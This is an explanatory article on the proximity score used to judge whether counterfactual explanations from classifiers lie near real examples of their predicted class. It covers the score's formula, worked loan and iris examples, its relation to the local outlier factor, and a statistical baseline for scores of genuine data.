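# Proximity scores for counterfactual explanations: how close a counterfactual lies to real examples of its predicted class

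## What is a counterfactual explanation, and when is one implausible?

A counterfactual explanation explains a decision by describing a similar case that would have been decided differently. The idea belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. In the usual example, a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that the same applicant would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Such explanations appeal because the applicant doesn't need to know how the software works. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which was written with European data protection law in mind. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods for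 producing such explanations.

The bank's software is a classifier, a function that takes a description of a case and returns a class, here "approve" or "refuse". Suppose it uses only two features, income and savings. Every applicant is a point on a plane, and the classifier divides the plane into areas of approval and refusal, separated by a line called the decision boundary. A learning algorithm fits that boundary to training data, which here means past applicants whose correct class the bank already knows. Those applicants occupy only part of the plane, but the classifier returns a class for every point on it, including combinations of income and savings that no real person has.

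To call one case similar to another, one also needs a distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a value and the median, and then adding up the results:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose an applicant earns £8,000 and has saved £2,000, and the MAD is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for savings. Raising their income to £25,000 without changing their savings is a change of 17,000/10,000, or 1.7.

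The ideal counterfactual, for Wachter and colleagues, alters the input as little as possible while still changing the outcome. They call it the "closest possible world", a notion they take from the philosophy of counterfactuals. To find it they hold the trained model fixed and search over inputs:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

Here x is the original input, x′ is a candidate, f(x′) is the model's output for that candidate and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises distance from the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The search raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. A distance that sums absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, so the resulting explanation usually fits in a sentence. Wachter and colleagues think that several different counterfactuals will often help a person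 more than the single closest one.

### How a minimal change goes wrong

Nothing in the formula requires x′ to describe a possible person, and in the first experiments it sometimes did not. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT entrance exam. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. The dataset codes race as 0 or 1, but with a plain squared distance, the search returned a race of 0.3 for one student and −1.0 for another. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned a grade-point average of −1.6 for a student who really had 3.7, and 8.4 for a student who had 2.7.

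The distance measure caused much of this problem. Grade averages span a far narrower range than exam scores, but a distance in raw units counts one grade point the same as one exam point. Once Wachter and colleagues scaled each feature by its MAD, the counterfactuals for both students left their grade averages unchanged and moved only their exam scores, to 32.4 and 34.9. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, they also kept every feature within the range found in the training data.

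Scaling and capping treat features one at a time, though, so neither rules out a combination that never occurs, such as the lowest income in the bank's records together with the largest savings. The problem is clearer with images, where a change too slight for a person to notice can flip a classifier's output, apparently because the altered image lies just outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the starting point.

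Keane and colleagues give a homelier case: a house with 2.312 rooms is very near a house with two rooms, and meaningless. They also reproduce a comparison on EEG signals, which are recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The real signal from the other class lay at a distance of 38.29 from the original. A synthetic one, which a search of Wachter's kind had produced, lay at only 3.88, but it contained a spike, and an outlier detector placed it outside the distribution of the data. (Keane and colleagues doubt that users would find either of the two plausible, the real one included.)

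Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) argue in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* that a counterfactual should suggest a plausible course of action. For example, it makes no sense to tell a customer that the bank refused them credit because they need to earn a negative amount.

A classifier can lead to that advice even when the search works correctly. Suppose the bank's model contains a term for income squared. For someone with £2,000 in savings, it approves incomes above £24,500, but it also approves incomes below −£500 because the squared term makes the score rise again at low incomes. No past applicant had a negative income, so no training example showed that approval there was wrong. The bank may never notice this second region, since no real applicant will fall in it. For the applicant on £8,000, an income of −£1,000 is a change of 0.9 and an income of £25,000 is a change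 of 1.7, so a search for the smallest change returns the negative income.

Standard models have such regions too. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained two classifiers on a two-dimensional version of the iris dataset, a small collection of flower measurements. Both reached a test accuracy of 0.78, but one had a small square of one class inside the region of another, and the other assigned a class to a far corner where it had no training examples. Laugel and colleagues see little harm in this for prediction, because a useful model has to generalise beyond its data. They object to taking an explanation from such a region, because a user cannot relate it to any known case.

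Plausibility in this sense is the degree to which a counterfactual resembles cases in the real data. A plausible counterfactual can still be infeasible. For example, a customer cannot become ten years younger, but a counterfactual that makes this change may describe an ordinary customer. The literature does not always distinguish plausibility from feasibility. Keane and colleagues found that some methods count a counterfactual as plausible because it changes the right features, and others because it stays near the original input.

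### Explaining a finished model

Laugel and colleagues work in a setting where implausible counterfactuals are hard to avoid. A separate program, the explainer, produces a post-hoc explanation after the model has been trained. In the strict version of this setting, the explainer can only submit inputs to the model and read the predicted classes. *Comparison-based Inverse Classification for Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool. The physician knows which measurements the tool requires and can run it at will, but doesn't know what kind of model it uses or which patients it was trained on.

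Such an explainer is popular largely because it works with any model. (The search method of Wachter and colleagues needs somewhat more, since efficient optimisation relies on computing how the output responds to small changes in each input.) But without data, an explainer cannot distinguish an ordinary income from an impossible one, because the model returns "approve" at both −£1,000 and £25,000. Even capping each feature at its observed range requires someone to know that range.

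Anyone who has the training data can check a counterfactual afterwards with the proximity score that Laugel and colleagues proposed in 2019. It compares the counterfactual with the nearest real example that the model correctly assigns to the same class. They also proposed a separate test of connectedness, which concerns the path between the two points. In both of their 2019 papers, they conclude that explainers need the training examples for now, even though a post-hoc explainer will not always have them.

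### Growing Spheres and HCLS

Two search methods supply most of the counterfactuals in Laugel's experiments. Growing Spheres, from the 2018 paper by Laugel and colleagues, looks for the closest point that the classifier labels differently. It has no information about where the boundary lies, so it samples in every direction. It first draws many random points in a small ball around the original input. If any of them belongs to another class, it halves the radius and draws again, until all the points drawn have the original class. It then samples successive shells, each slightly further out, and stops at the first that contains a point of another class, keeping the nearest if there are several. A second step simplifies the result by resetting changed features to their original values, smallest change first, as long as the class stays different from the original. In a test on news articles with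 58 features, 80 per cent of the explanations changed ten features or fewer.

The same paper shows that the output can be far from real cases. Laugel and colleagues trained an accurate classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, then used Growing Spheres to turn one digit into the other. The results were not proper digits, and a person would probably have taken each for a noisy copy of the original, with stray pixels all over the picture. Laugel and colleagues did not count this as a failure, because they wanted to show what the classifier does, "not the reality it is approximating". In an earlier version, *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) accepted outright that the generated cases might be absurd. That is reasonable for some purposes, since an engineer looking for faults in the bank's model would want to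 know that it approves negative incomes. The refused applicant has no use for that information, and the 2019 papers focus on the applicant.

HCLS, short for hill-climbing and local search, sets a budget for how far the input may move and looks for the highest probability of the desired class within that budget. Lash, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Generalized Inverse Classification* (2016) to recommend changes to patients and students. The search starts at the original input. In each round it creates a batch of candidates, 15 in the experiments, by adding random noise to one feature at a time, scaled to the feature's spread in the training data. If a candidate exceeds the budget or breaks a limit on a feature, the method moves it to the nearest permitted point. The search then moves to the best candidate if that one improves on the current position. The experiments ran for 300 rounds.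 On data about Portuguese school students, HCLS and two related methods lowered the average predicted probability of a grade of C or worse from about 70 to 62 per cent at a budget of three.

Lash and colleagues' framework lets the user declare which features cannot change and set lower and upper bounds for the rest. A lower bound of zero on income, for example, would exclude the negative salary. How well this works depends on the bounds, and like capping, it does not check whether the combination of values is plausible.

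Growing Spheres stops just across the boundary, while HCLS continues as long as the probability rises and the budget lasts. Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS counterfactuals may therefore lie further from the original input. Whether the extra distance brings them closer to real cases depends on the model. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the predicted probability rises steadily as a point moves directly away from the boundary, even where there are no data. The choice of budget therefore matters a good deal. In one illustration, Laugel and colleagues based it on the distance to a real, correctly classified example.

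### Two meanings of "proximity"

Researchers use the word "proximity" both for the distance from a counterfactual to the original input and for its distance to real data. Laugel's group has used both senses. Their 2017 paper on Growing Spheres uses the word for closeness to the input, whereas their 2019 workshop paper uses it for closeness to real examples and treats distance from the input separately, as the main measure of quality. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) adopted the newer sense along with the formula.

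Most of the field instead uses "proximity" to mean closeness to the original input. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) uses the term this way, as does the survey by Keane and colleagues. The direction of the scale can also differ. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) defines proximity as the negative of the average distance from the original input, so higher is better. Under that convention, "lower proximity" means a counterfactual is further from the input, whereas a lower score in Laugel's means it is closer to the data.

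Recent papers still use different terms for a counterfactual's distance from the original input and for how well it fits the data. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, calls the first "proximity" and uses "plausibility" for how well a counterfactual fits an estimated distribution of the data. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) also calls the first "proximity", but it calls the average distance to nearby training examples "closeness". *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the clearest pair of names, "change distance" and "plausibility". In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), which sorts the evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues write that inconsistent terms make work throughout explainable AI hard to compare.

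From here on, "change distance" means the distance between the original input and the counterfactual, and "proximity score" means Laugel's measure of closeness to real examples, regardless of the terms used in each paper. The two measures can rank counterfactuals differently, as the loan example shows. Suppose the nearest real customer whom the bank's model correctly approves earns £26,000 and has saved £3,000. The counterfactual with an income of −£1,000 has a change distance of 0.9 but lies 2.9 from that customer. The one with an income of £25,000 has a larger change distance, 1.7, but lies 0.3 from the customer. Whether 0.3 is a small distance depends on how far apart approved customers usually are.

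## How is the proximity score calculated?

The proximity score, P, is a counterfactual's distance from the nearest real example of its predicted class, divided by that example's distance from its own nearest neighbour in the class. The counterfactual with an income of £25,000 lies 0.3 from the nearest approved customer. If that customer's nearest approved neighbour is also 0.3 away, P is 1, and the counterfactual is about as close to the real examples as they are to each other. If the neighbour is only 0.03 away, P is 10.

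Laugel and colleagues gave the formula in their 2019 workshop paper. Write f for the classifier and E(x) for the counterfactual that an explainer E finds for the input x. From the training data, keep only the examples that f correctly predicts to be in f(E(x)), the class it assigns to the counterfactual. These examples form the reference set, R. Then find the member of R that is nearest to the counterfactual:

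$$a_0=\arg\min_{x_i\in R} d(E(x),x_i)$$

Finally, divide the distance to a₀ by the distance from a₀ to its nearest neighbour in R:

$$P(E(x))=\frac{d(E(x),a_0)}{\min_{x_i\in R,\;x_i\neq a_0} d(a_0,x_i)}$$

P is 0 when the counterfactual coincides with a reference example, and it has no upper limit. The calculation takes little compute. With 1,000 approved customers, it requires 1,000 distances to find a₀ and another 999 to find its neighbour.

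### The reason for each step

The reference set contains only training examples of the predicted class, so a counterfactual approval has to resemble real approvals. A Growing Spheres counterfactual often lies very near the refused applicant it started from, and near other refused applicants too. If those applicants counted, almost any small change would score well, which would make the score too weak a test of plausibility.

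The model must also have classified those examples correctly. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* expresses this as the overlap between the points that the classifier labels positive and the examples whose true label is positive. The overlap excludes applicants whom the model approves by mistake, so a counterfactual cannot score well by resembling one of them. It also excludes creditworthy applicants whom the model rejects.

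This step relies on the recorded labels being right. In his doctoral thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, Laugel (2020) uses correctly classified training examples in the same way for his test of connectedness. He treats them as the user's trustworthy prior knowledge, but concedes that this assumption is debatable because some training labels may be wrong.

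The workshop paper uses only the nearest example, a₀, because it argues that one similar case is enough to guarantee plausibility. It divides the counterfactual's distance from a₀ by a₀'s distance from the rest of the data, since a raw distance has no obvious meaning. Its standard is that the two distances should be about equal, which makes P roughly 1. The paper notes that P corresponds to the local outlier factor, an established outlier score, with the neighbourhood set to one example.

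The workshop paper's printed formula omits the condition that x_i differs from a₀. Taken literally, the formula always divides by zero, because the member of R closest to a₀ is a₀ itself. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* states the condition explicitly. The same mistake is easy to make in code, since a standard nearest-neighbour search for a point in its own dataset returns that point first. Even with a₀ excluded, P is undefined if a₀ has an exact duplicate, for instance if two approved customers have the same income and savings. Anyone who computes P on real records therefore has to decide whether to merge duplicates.

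### Four approved applicants

Suppose a small bank's model has correctly approved four applicants: A(2, 2), B(2, 3), C(3, 2) and D(8, 2). The first number is income in units of £10,000 and the second is savings in units of £5,000, so A earns £20,000 and has saved £10,000. These units are the MADs from the earlier loan example. All distances are straight-line distances.

The model also approves three counterfactuals. The first, e1, is at (2, 1.5) and matches A except for slightly smaller savings. The second, e2, is at (2, −2), which means savings of minus £10,000. The third, e3, is at (6, 2), which means an income of £60,000, and is in the wide gap between C and D.

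For e1, the nearest approved applicant is A, which is 0.5 away. A's nearest neighbours, B and C, are both 1 away from A, so P is 0.5/1, or 0.5. For e2, the nearest approved applicant is again A, but it is 4 away, so P is 4/1, or 4. For e3, the nearest is D, which is 2 away. D's nearest neighbour, C, is 5 away from D, so P is 2/5, or 0.4.

P therefore ranks e3 as the most plausible of the three, even though e3 is four times as far from its nearest approved applicant as e1 is. This happens because D is isolated, and dividing the gap of 2 by D's large neighbour distance gives a small score.

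An alternative is to divide by a typical distance for the whole class. The pairwise-scaled distance keeps the same numerator but divides it by the average distance between pairs of reference examples:

$$\frac{d(E(x),a_0)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)}$$

Here n is the number of examples in R. The four applicants form six pairs, with distances of 1, 1, 1.41, 5, 6 and 6.08, and the average is about 3.42. Dividing by it reverses the order of e1 and e3:

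| Counterfactual | Nearest example | Distance to it | That example's neighbour distance | P | Pairwise-scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 (2, 1.5) | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| e2 (2, −2) | A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.17 |
| e3 (6, 2) | D | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.59 |

In the last column, every counterfactual of the same class has the same denominator, so pairwise scaling never changes the order of the raw distances within a class. It only puts the distances on a scale that allows rough comparison between datasets. P can change the order because its denominator depends on which example is nearest.

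### Local and global yardsticks

Whether e3 deserves its good score depends on what D represents. Dividing by D's neighbour distance makes sense if the bank has few high earners, so that gaps of £50,000 between them are normal. In that case an applicant on £60,000 is not unusual, and dividing by the smaller distances in the crowded group around A would be too strict. But D might also be a typing error, or a customer whom the bank approved for some exceptional reason. Then D's isolation is a reason to distrust it as a model for anyone else, but it still lowers P.

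*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* justifies the denominator in a way that does not match its effect. The paper says that a₀ should be close to the rest of the data and that this requirement "gives rise to" the relative measure. But for a given distance between the counterfactual and a₀, P falls as a₀ gets further from its neighbours. A counterfactual with an income of £130,000 and savings of £10,000 has an income £50,000 above any approved applicant's, and its P is 5/5, or 1. A counterfactual with A's income and savings of £2,500 is 1.5 from A and has a P of 1.5. The formula gives the first a better score, even though the second is close to three real applicants.

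*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) addresses this risk for a related measure, the plain distance to the nearest neighbour in the target class. A short distance indicates plausibility only if the neighbour is itself plausible, and it may be an outlier. The paper therefore averages the distance over a sample from the target class. Averaged over all four applicants, the distances are 2.28 for e1, 5.08 for e2 and 3.28 for e3, which puts e1 ahead of e3 again.

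Dividing by the average pairwise distance instead assumes that one spacing is typical of the whole class. This assumption fits badly when the class consists of separate groups, because the distances between groups dominate the average. The average is 1.14 among A, B and C, and including D triples it. P works better for e2, which has negative savings. The larger average reduces e2's pairwise-scaled distance to only 1.17, although e2 is far from D and four times as far from A as A's neighbours are.

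P also jumps where the nearest example changes. The midpoint between C and D is an income of £55,000. At £55,100, the nearest example is D, and P is about 0.5. At £54,900, it is C, whose own neighbour is only 1 away, and P is about 2.5. This £200 difference in income changes P by a factor of five, while the pairwise-scaled distance stays at 0.73. A method that searched for counterfactuals with a low P would therefore favour D's side of the midpoint, for a reason that has little to do with plausibility.

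### The choice of distance

P is a ratio, so multiplying every feature by the same number leaves it unchanged, but changing the unit of only one feature can change it. If the bank counts savings in units of £500 instead of £5,000, e1 is 5 away from A instead of 0.5. A's nearest neighbour, C, is still 1 away because it differs from A only in income, so P for e1 rises from 0.5 to 5. The score for e3 remains 0.4. Scaling by the MAD, as Wachter and colleagues proposed for measuring changes, is one way to choose the units before computing P.

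The workshop paper lets d be whatever distance the explainer uses, and gives the example of a method that counts how many features differ. With that distance, all three of the bank's counterfactuals get a P of exactly 1, because each differs from its nearest approved applicant in one feature, and that applicant also differs from a neighbour in one feature. The count treats negative savings the same as slightly smaller savings. It is therefore of little use for judging closeness to numerical data, though it may be sensible for a search to minimise. If two explainers use different distances, comparing their scores requires choosing one distance for both.

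### Who proposed the pairwise version?

According to Dembinsky and colleagues' review of evaluation measures, two 2019 papers by Laugel's group use a pairwise normalisation, which compares the distance between the counterfactual and the input with average distances between random pairs in the dataset. The review's interactive online version, hosted by DFKI (the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence), describes the papers the same way.

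The workshop formula does neither. Its numerator is the distance to a real example, and its denominator is that example's neighbour distance. The numerator makes the larger difference. Suppose the refused applicant earns £20,000 and has no savings, so they are at (2, 0). The change distances to e1, e2 and e3 are 1.5, 2 and 4.47. Dividing them by 3.42 gives 0.44, 0.59 and 1.31. The counterfactual with negative savings now scores much better than e3, because the ratio measures how far the applicant has to move, not whether anyone like the counterfactual exists.

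Laugel's group published three papers on counterfactuals in 2019, including the workshop paper. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel and colleagues find the same nearest, correctly classified example as in P. They use its distance as the radius of a region in which to sample points for their connectedness test. The test gives a yes or no for each counterfactual and uses no average over pairs. The third paper, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, is also about connectedness, and its abstract doesn't mention a ratio like P.

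In a thesis chapter that draws on both of the connectedness papers, Laugel reports the distance between input and counterfactual as a plain Euclidean distance averaged over many inputs, with no scaling. On a German credit dataset, for instance, the average is 0.82 for Growing Spheres and 1.78 for HCLS. Laugel mentions an average pairwise distance once in the chapter, when discussing how many artificial points the connectedness test should generate. That average is between the generated points, not between real examples, and it does not scale any score.

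Nothing in these sources supports crediting Laugel with the pairwise-scaled distance or the ratio that the review describes. The evidence for *Unjustified Classification Regions* is less direct, because it comes from the abstract and the related thesis chapter. A researcher who uses either ratio would do better to print the formula than to cite the workshop paper for it. The DFKI entry also lists Laugel's measure under distances to the training data in general, but the workshop formula belongs with the measures that compare a counterfactual with examples of one class, which the entry lists separately.

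### The iris demonstration

Laugel and colleagues illustrated P on the two-feature iris data, which have three classes of flower. Using the software's default settings, they trained a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows curved class boundaries, on 70 per cent of the flowers. It classified 80 per cent of the remaining flowers correctly. They then used Growing Spheres and HCLS to generate counterfactuals for flowers in the test set.

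For one of these flowers, the Growing Spheres counterfactual had a P of 0.82, which means it was slightly closer to its nearest reference flower than that flower was to its own neighbour. The HCLS counterfactual had a P of 12.98. A score that high can come from a large numerator or from a very small denominator, for example if a₀ has a near-duplicate. Here the plot shows the HCLS point far from the training flowers of its class, so at least the numerator was large. Without a plot, reporting both distances along with P would help.

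Laugel and colleagues also computed P for the HCLS counterfactuals of the whole test set. Of these, 86.7 per cent scored between 0 and 3, and the rest scored around 14. A 30 per cent test set from the full iris dataset of 150 flowers has 45 flowers, so about 39 counterfactuals were in the lower range and about six in the higher one. Those six may lie close together, since HCLS searches from different flowers can converge, but the paper does not report whether they do.

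This is enough to support the paper's conclusion that post-hoc methods sometimes produce counterfactuals far from any real example of the class. It is not enough to rank the two methods, because the paper gives only one score for Growing Spheres and does not state the budget for HCLS. Laugel's thesis also describes a failure of Growing Spheres on a two-feature iris dataset. He set the support vector machine to follow the training data very closely, and for a flower at the edge of the data, Growing Spheres returned a counterfactual in an empty region. He shows this with a plot but gives no value of P.

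The range from 0 to 3 is also wide by the workshop paper's own standard. A counterfactual with a P of 2.9 is almost three times as far from its nearest reference flower as that flower is from its neighbour, yet it falls in the same group as one with a P of 0.82. The paper sets no cut-off between plausible and implausible scores, and it does not report scores for the real flowers under the same formula.

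## What score would a real example of the class receive?

Laugel and colleagues expect a plausible counterfactual to score roughly 1. That standard makes sense only if real members of the class also score roughly 1, and the four approved applicants suggest that some don't. Suppose the bank scores each applicant against the other three, as if that applicant were a counterfactual. A scores 0.71, B and C score 1, and D scores 5. D is a real customer whom the model correctly approved, but D scores worse than the counterfactual with negative savings, which scored 4.

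Four applicants are too few to support a conclusion. However, the ratio was used earlier to detect outliers, and anyone who builds an outlier detector has to ask how many genuine cases it rejects.

### An outlier rule from 1998

De Ridder, Tax and Duin used the ratio in 1998 in a comparison of one-class classification methods, which are trained on examples of only one class and decide whether a new case belongs to it. Their rule accepts the case if the ratio is at most 1 and otherwise treats it as an outlier. In *KNNDD*, the rule's documentation page in the ELKI data-mining library, Schubert credits it to the 1998 paper. Laugel's group cites only the local outlier factor (LOF), which dates from 2000.

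*One-class classification* (Tax, 2001) derives the rule from a simple density estimate. A ball is grown around the new case until it reaches the nearest example, and another is grown around that example until it reaches its own nearest neighbour. Each ball captures one example, so the larger ball indicates the lower density. The rule accepts the new case if the density there is at least as high as at its nearest example, which happens exactly when P is 1 or less.

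This derivation also shows that cut-offs other than 1 are hard to interpret, because their meaning depends on the number of features. With d features, the volume of a ball grows with the dth power of its radius, so the estimated density at the new case is 1/Pᵈ times the density at its neighbour. A P of 2 therefore means a quarter of the neighbour's density when there are two features, but about a thousandth when there are ten.

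In Tax's experiments, the rule worked well on small samples from classes with sharp edges. It performed very poorly on larger, noisy datasets because some training examples were remote, as Customer D is.

### Is P the same as LOF with one neighbour?

LOF compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues show why this is needed in *LOF* (2000), using a dataset of 502 points: 400 in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and two outliers. One outlier lies just outside the tight cluster, but it is closer to that cluster than the points of the loose cluster are to each other. A single distance limit for the whole dataset cannot flag this outlier without also flagging much of the loose cluster. P divides by a local distance for the same reason.

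The definition of LOF has three steps. Let k be the number of neighbours, Nₖ(p) the k nearest neighbours of p, and dₖ(o) the distance from o to its kth nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from p to o is the ordinary distance, except that it never falls below dₖ(o):

$$\mathrm{reach}_k(p,o)=\max\{d_k(o),\,d(p,o)\}$$

The local reachability density of p is one divided by the average reachability distance from p to its neighbours:

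$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(p)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\mathrm{reach}_k(p,o)\right)^{-1}$$

LOF is the average density of the neighbours relative to the density of p:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(p)}$$

Now set k to 1 and let p be a counterfactual. Write r for its distance to the nearest reference example, a₀, and s for the distance from a₀ to its own nearest neighbour, a₁, so that P is r/s. Assume there are no ties or duplicates. The reachability distance from p to a₀ is the larger of r and s, so the density at p is 1/max(r, s). The reachability distance from a₀ to a₁ is s, because a₁ has a₀ at distance s and so its own nearest neighbour cannot be further away than that. The density at a₀ is therefore 1/s, and

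$$\mathrm{LOF}_1(p)=\frac{\max(r,s)}{s}=\max(1,P)$$

The result is the same if the counterfactual itself joins the dataset before the calculation.

So Laugel and colleagues are right that P corresponds to LOF with one neighbour for scores above 1, but wrong for scores below 1. The HCLS counterfactual for the iris flower gets 12.98 from both formulas. The Growing Spheres counterfactual has a P of 0.82 and a LOF of 1, and its LOF would still be 1 if its P were 0.1. Among the bank's counterfactuals, e1 and e3 both have a LOF of 1, so e3 loses the doubtful advantage it has under P. The difference matters to someone who ranks counterfactuals or averages their scores, but not to someone who only wants to reject scores above some limit of 1 or more.

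Breunig's group included the minimum in the reachability distance to reduce random variation among points very close to an example. Tax sees a drawback, which is that a point near the edge of a class becomes hard to tell from one deep inside a tight cluster. The loss seems small for plausibility. A counterfactual at a tenth of the usual distance from a real customer is not obviously more plausible than one at half that distance, since both are closer to a customer than customers usually are to each other.

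Breunig and colleagues also suggest handling duplicates by counting only neighbours at different positions. The denominator of P would then be the distance from a₀ to the nearest customer who differs from it.

### The scores of randomly scattered data

The papers that propose P for counterfactuals give no baseline for how often a genuine example scores above 1 or above 3, but a short calculation gives one for the simplest kind of data. Suppose the examples of a class form a Poisson process, meaning they are scattered independently with the same average density everywhere. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses this model for a related purpose, to find the distribution of the ratio between two of a point's own neighbour distances. One reason it gives is that the resulting formulas are convenient.

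A fresh example comes from the same process as the reference examples but is not in the reference set. Let r be its distance to its nearest reference example, a₀. Its P is at most t if the nearest neighbour of a₀ is at least r/t away from a₀. In that case, neither the ball of radius r around the fresh example nor the ball of radius r/t around a₀ contains any reference example other than a₀. The centre of the second ball lies on the surface of the first.

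In a Poisson process with density ρ, a region of volume W is empty with probability e^(−ρW). Let V be the volume of the first ball and u(t)V the volume of the two balls together, counting their overlap once. The factor u(t) does not depend on r, because both balls grow in proportion. Adding up over all possible positions of a₀ gives

$$\Pr(P\le t)=\int_0^\infty \rho\,e^{-\rho\,u(t)\,V}\,dV=\frac{1}{u(t)}=\frac{|B(0,1)|}{|B(0,1)\cup B(q,1/t)|}$$

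Here B(c, R) is the ball with centre c and radius R, q is any point on the surface of the unit ball, and the bars denote volume. The distribution depends only on the number of dimensions, not on the density ρ.

In one dimension the balls are intervals. For t = 1, one runs from −1 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2. Together they cover a length of 3, the first covers 2, and the share of fresh examples with a P of at most 1 is 2/3. The same calculation for other cases gives this table:

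| Dimensions | P ≤ 0.5 | P ≤ 1 | P ≤ 2 | P ≤ 3 | Score that 5% of fresh examples exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.857 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.622 | 0.878 | 0.944 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.593 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.06 |

Earlier work on mutual nearest neighbours confirms the values for a P of 1. Tax observes that the 1998 rule accepts a left-out example only if it would be the nearest neighbour of its own nearest neighbour. The share of genuine examples with a P of at most 1 is therefore the share of points in such mutual pairs.

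Bahadır and Ceyhan (2016), in *On the Number of Reflexive and Shared Nearest Neighbor Pairs*, prove that the expected number of mutual pairs among n random points on a line segment is exactly n/3 when n is at least 3. Two adjacent points form a mutual pair if the gap between them is smaller than the gaps on either side. Each of the three gaps is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/3. For the pair at each end of the segment, there are only two gaps to compare, so the probability is 1/2. Adding these probabilities gives n/3 pairs, so on average two thirds of the points belong to a mutual pair.

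In *Analytical calculation of neighborhood order probabilities for high dimensional Poissonic processes*, Terçariol, Kiipper and Martinez derive formulas for Poisson data in any number of dimensions and check them by simulation. The formulas give 2/3 on a line, 6π/(8π + 3√3) in the plane and 16/27 in space, which round to the table's 0.667, 0.622 and 0.593. The values approach 1/2 as the number of dimensions grows.

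Tax's simulations, with uniform data and 1,000 runs for each setting, match the formula less closely as dimensions are added. The rule accepted 67 per cent of genuine examples in one dimension, 64 per cent in two, 62 per cent in three and 61 per cent in ten. For ten dimensions, the formula gives 52 per cent. Some disagreement is expected because the formula assumes unlimited data, while a finite sample has edges whose influence grows with the number of dimensions. Either way, the rule rejects between a third and a half of the cases it should accept.

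### One cut-off does not suit all data

If a bank used only two features, a cut-off of 1 would reject about 38 per cent of its genuine customers. Even the looser standard of a P of roughly 1 depends heavily on the number of features. About 10 per cent of new examples score between 0.9 and 1.1 with two features, compared with nearly 99 per cent with 50.

In 50 dimensions, the nearest-neighbour distances are all nearly equal, and their ratios close to 1, because a ball's volume grows so quickly with its radius. Increasing the radius by a tenth multiplies the volume by about 117, compared with 1.21 in the plane. The number of examples in a ball depends on its volume, so a small increase in radius takes the ball from almost certainly empty to almost certainly containing a neighbour.

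A P of 1.5 is therefore unremarkable with two features but would be very unusual with 50. Low scores also become rarer: a quarter of new examples score 0.5 or less with two features, but virtually none do with 50. A counterfactual that scores this low with 50 features is much closer to one real example than real examples are to each other, and may be little more than a copy of it.

The relevant number of dimensions can be smaller than the number of columns in the dataset. If customers' savings rise closely with their income, the customers lie near a line in the plane, and their scores should look more like those in the table's first row. Researchers usually have to estimate this effective number of dimensions from the data. Bahadır and Ceyhan mention that counts of points that share a nearest neighbour are of interest for this purpose.

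The baseline also gives a reason not to average P over many counterfactuals. In one dimension, the share of fresh examples that score above t is 1/(2t + 1) for t ≥ 0.5. This falls so slowly that the theoretical average is infinite. In two dimensions, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so a few extreme scores can still dominate the mean of a sample. The median and the share of scores above a stated limit are more stable.

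The plane is the natural comparison for the two-feature iris data. The Growing Spheres counterfactual's P of 0.82 is at the 51st percentile for genuine examples in the plane, and the HCLS counterfactual's 12.98 is at about the 99.7th.

Of the HCLS counterfactuals for the 45 flowers in the test set, six (13.3 per cent) scored above 3. At the baseline rate of 5.6 per cent, two or three of 45 real examples would score that high, so the difference would not be convincing by itself. But all six scored around 14, and only about 0.3 per cent of real examples in the plane would score 13 or more. This strengthens the conclusion that HCLS sometimes produces counterfactuals far from the data, though the six may not be separate failures.

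Iris measurements, however, cluster by species, unlike points from a uniform Poisson process. A near-duplicate or an isolated flower can produce scores that are rare in uniform data.

### Scoring real examples alongside the counterfactual

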